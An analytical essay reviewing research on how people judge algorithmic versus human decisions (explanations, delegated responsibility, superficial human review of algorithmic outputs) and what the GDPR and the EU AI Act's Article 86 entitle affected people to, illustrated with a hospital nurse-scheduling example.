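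Decisions about vacation on a hospital ward differ from decisions about a daycare place or a marketing job. A nurse deals with the same planner for years and can usually ask why a decision was made, so she may take a missing reason more personally from the planner than from an unknown official. This could produce the 2021 pattern, but no experiment has tested it. Henning and Langenbach's three cases do show that the effect of giving reasons depends on the setting, even when the same people judge all three.

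Participants in the 2021 study imagined being refused themselves, while Henning and Langenbach's participants read about other people being refused. This difference seems unlikely to explain the conflicting results, because Malin and colleagues' participants also imagined their own rejection. In the meta-analysis, people who were personally affected by the decision did not react significantly differently from people who were not. The dislike of algorithms may also persist when decisions have real consequences. *People's reactions to decisions by human vs. algorithmic decision-makers* (Wesche, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) reports that algorithmic personnel selection can reduce trust and acceptance both in imagined scenarios and in studies with real incentives.

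The existing experiments can therefore separate the effects of different reasons, at least for public decisions, but they can't separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the workplace. To do that, researchers would have to repeat the vacation scenario with both norms and individual reasons, and ask about informational justice as well as general fairness. They would need about 1,000 people just to detect an interaction of 0.35 standard deviations between any two of these levels of reasons.

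## Who answers for a delegated decision, and can an unfair one be made to look fair?

In the second part of the 2021 study, participants switched to the role of decision-maker and could hand the decision to an automated system. According to Schlicker and colleagues, those who delegated an unpleasant decision often placed responsibility outside themselves. When a decision-recipient asked for reasons, they also responded differently, presumably from participants who had kept the decision. The abstracts don't give the number of people who delegated or the content of their answers.

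Schlicker and Langer, in *The Role of XAI in the Comparison of Human and Automated Agents* (2023), call these analyses exploratory, meaning that they search the data for patterns the researchers did not set out to test. Such a search can suggest a hypothesis, but it often turns up patterns by chance, so the hypothesis has to be tested in a new study. Participants also chose whether to delegate. People who dislike taking blame may have been more likely to delegate, and they might have answered differently even if they hadn't. To find out whether delegating itself changes the answers, researchers would have to decide at random who delegates.

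If the pattern holds, it complicates the first part of the study. Suppose the program's explanation is that Jonas got the week because he covered more shifts. Maria understands this, but wants to know why shifts should count for more than a hospital appointment. The program can't justify the rule, because it only applies it. Somebody at the hospital chose the rule and could defend it or change it. If the planner just says that the system decided, Maria has an explanation, but nobody will justify the decision to her.

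### Who takes the blame?

Newer experiments differ on whether a machine relieves people of responsibility, and the result seems to depend on whether researchers ask the person who decides or an onlooker.

In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system that offered them one, two, four or six possible actions, and they made 700 decisions with each version. They felt less responsible but made better decisions when the system offered a single action than when it offered several. They rejected the single action in 22 of the 700 decisions, or about 3%. Participants had little reason to reject a proposal that was usually right, so the low rate doesn't prove that they approved carelessly.

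Delegation may also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, warn that delegating can make people less honest, and that the way they instruct the machine matters. Refusing a vacation isn't dishonest, but a planner who would find it hard to turn Maria down in person might tell a program to keep July absences to a minimum.

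Onlookers seem less forgiving. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), 633 participants could spend points to punish decision-makers, some of whom had followed selfish advice from a human or an AI. Participants also rated responsibility on a scale where higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser and less for the decision-maker. When decision-makers followed selfish advice, the average score was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI. The difference is statistically significant but less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so participants assigned almost as much responsibility to an AI adviser as to a human one.

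*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. People judged an unfair split as even less appropriate when a machine made it on someone's behalf.

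Together, these results suggest that a planner who confirms a program's refusal may feel that the decision isn't really theirs, while the nurse still thinks the planner should answer for it. This is an inference, because the experiments used quite different tasks. To test it, researchers would have to ask both planners and nurses about the same real refusals.

### A clear explanation of a biased rule

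A good explanation can make a biased rule seem fairer without changing it. For example, a ward might call each full-time nurse 12 times a year to cover for a sick colleague, and each part-time nurse 6 times. All of them say yes to half the calls, so full-timers cover six shifts and part-timers three. When two nurses want the same week off, the program gives it to whoever covered more shifts. A part-timer who competes with a full-timer therefore always loses, although both are equally willing to help. If most of the part-timers are women, the rule also puts women at a disadvantage.

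The hospital now adds a polite, clear and true letter to each refusal: "We are sorry that we cannot grant your request. Your colleague covered six shifts this year, and you covered three." In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, causal reasons raised the rating of automated decisions by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale. If the letter had the same effect, an average rating of 3.0 would rise to about 4.2, but part-timers would still win none of these conflicts. To remove the bias, the hospital could compare the share of calls that each nurse accepted. Both nurses would then have a rate of 50%, and the hospital could decide between them on another basis, such as need.

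The letter might help a part-timer who thinks to ask how often the ward called her colleague. But it covers only one decision, and she would need figures for the whole ward to see that part-timers always lose out.

A soothing explanation can also do harm by discouraging complaints, which are one way institutions discover bad rules. The business school of HKUST (2026), a university in Hong Kong, tells managers that people may accept bad news more readily from AI, which can reduce the backlash against unpopular decisions. It says managers must use this advantage ethically, and calls for clear explanations and formal appeals. A hospital's management would welcome less backlash, even though backlash may be the part-time nurses' best chance of getting the rule changed.

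Still, perceptions matter in their own right. Schlicker and Langer point out that perceived justice affects motivation and job satisfaction. A nurse who feels wronged by a fair rule may stop covering for colleagues. Feeling respected is also part of being treated well, whatever the outcome. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) compare several theories of why people should be able to contest court decisions that involve AI. Some value contestation because it corrects errors, others because it respects people as rational agents or as members of a community, even if the judgment stays the same.

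On the second view, the hospital owes Maria its reasons even if they don't improve her rating of the decision. But this argument only supports giving true reasons. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish explanations that are faithful to what a system does from ones that are merely plausible. A plausible but false reason might earn the same ratings as a true one, but Maria would be arguing against a rule the program never used.

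### When a human barely checks the machine

Human review can make a decision look fairer in the same way. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Participants saw the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. Human review removed this gap, even when the human barely scrutinized the recommendation.

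The University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), an abstract for a talk on this research, describes five conditions: an algorithm alone, and a thorough or a brief review by a human judge with or without algorithmic help. If the participants of both experiments divided evenly among these five, each would have about 1,530 people. By the formula applied earlier to the 2021 study, the smallest reliably detectable difference between a thorough and a brief review is then

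$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{1530} + \frac{1}{1530}} \approx 0.10$$

standard deviations. This is a rough estimate, but it makes a small sample an unlikely reason for the missing difference.

This result is slightly puzzling, though. In their 2022 experiments on robot judges, Chen and colleagues found that the human advantage depended more on beliefs about accuracy and thorough consideration than on voice. If people care about thoroughness, a quick glance should satisfy them less than a careful review. Perhaps they assume that a judge who signs a decision has thought about it, whatever the case description says.

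Human review closed the gap in perceived fairness completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals. The published abstract doesn't explain why, but evidence from real courts gives some grounds for their doubts. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research on judges who received AI recommendations. Following the recommendations appeared to reduce both incarceration and reoffending, and the advice also narrowed the gap between men and women. But when the AI recommended probation for low-risk offenders, judges disproportionately refused alternatives to prison for Black defendants. In these cases, the racial disparity arose during human review, which makes decisions look fairer to most people.

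Nominal oversight may legitimize a flawed algorithmic process, a danger that Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues call *human-washing*. The results of *Don't blame me* make this more worrying, because a reviewer who sees a single proposal may also feel less responsible for it. On the ward, a planner who clicks "confirm" under a finished roster could make the part-timers' refusals look fair without noticing the pattern. To tell whether a review is genuine, the hospital would have to look at what reviewers do, such as how often they overrule the program and why.

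### What EU law gives the people affected

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, recounts the case. An algorithm had rated a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract, and the company refused to explain why, partly by invoking trade secrets. The Court required an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. Metikoš and van Domselaar add that the Court saw the right's main purpose as letting people contest decisions.

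They also note that the GDPR right covers only solely automated decisions. This gives an institution two reasons to add nominal human oversight, because a human signature can make a decision seem fairer and may also remove the duty to explain it. A court might not accept a rubber stamp as human involvement, but the person affected would first have to find out that nobody had really reviewed the decision.

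Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, closes part of this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply even if a human has the final say (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*).

| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones | Those based on the output of a high-risk AI system |
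| What the explanation must contain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

Requiring an explanation of the system's role is useful because an honest answer would reveal that the planner merely confirmed the program's proposal. But Article 86 applies only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A dismissal would probably be serious enough, but a refused week of vacation could easily fall short. The article also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

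It is not entirely clear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The article falls under the Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments of July 2026 kept that date. However, the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main rules on the high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The delay covers most of the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself. A deployer could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can use the right until then.

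If a high-risk system is already in use when the postponed rules take effect, the Act applies to its operators only once the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Read literally, these rules could leave a private hospital's old scheduling program outside Article 86 unless its design changes significantly.

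Even where the right applies, it only partly matches what people want to know. In their 2024 interviews, Schmude and colleagues grouped participants' questions into four categories: the data, the system's context, its use and its technical specifications. They also distinguished three kinds of explanation. For example, an alarm clock rings because a circuit closed, because it is designed to ring at the set time, or because its owner wants enough time before work. Participants who saw high risks wanted the third kind.

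Article 86 mainly calls for the first two kinds. Its wording doesn't oblige a hospital to tell Maria why it handed vacation requests to a program. BEUC reads the right more broadly, to include the system's purpose, and wants official guidelines to specify what deployers must disclose. Someone who has just lost a week off may care more about how to appeal. Some interviewees tried to leave the understanding to someone else, and a letter can help people like them only if it names a person they can talk to.
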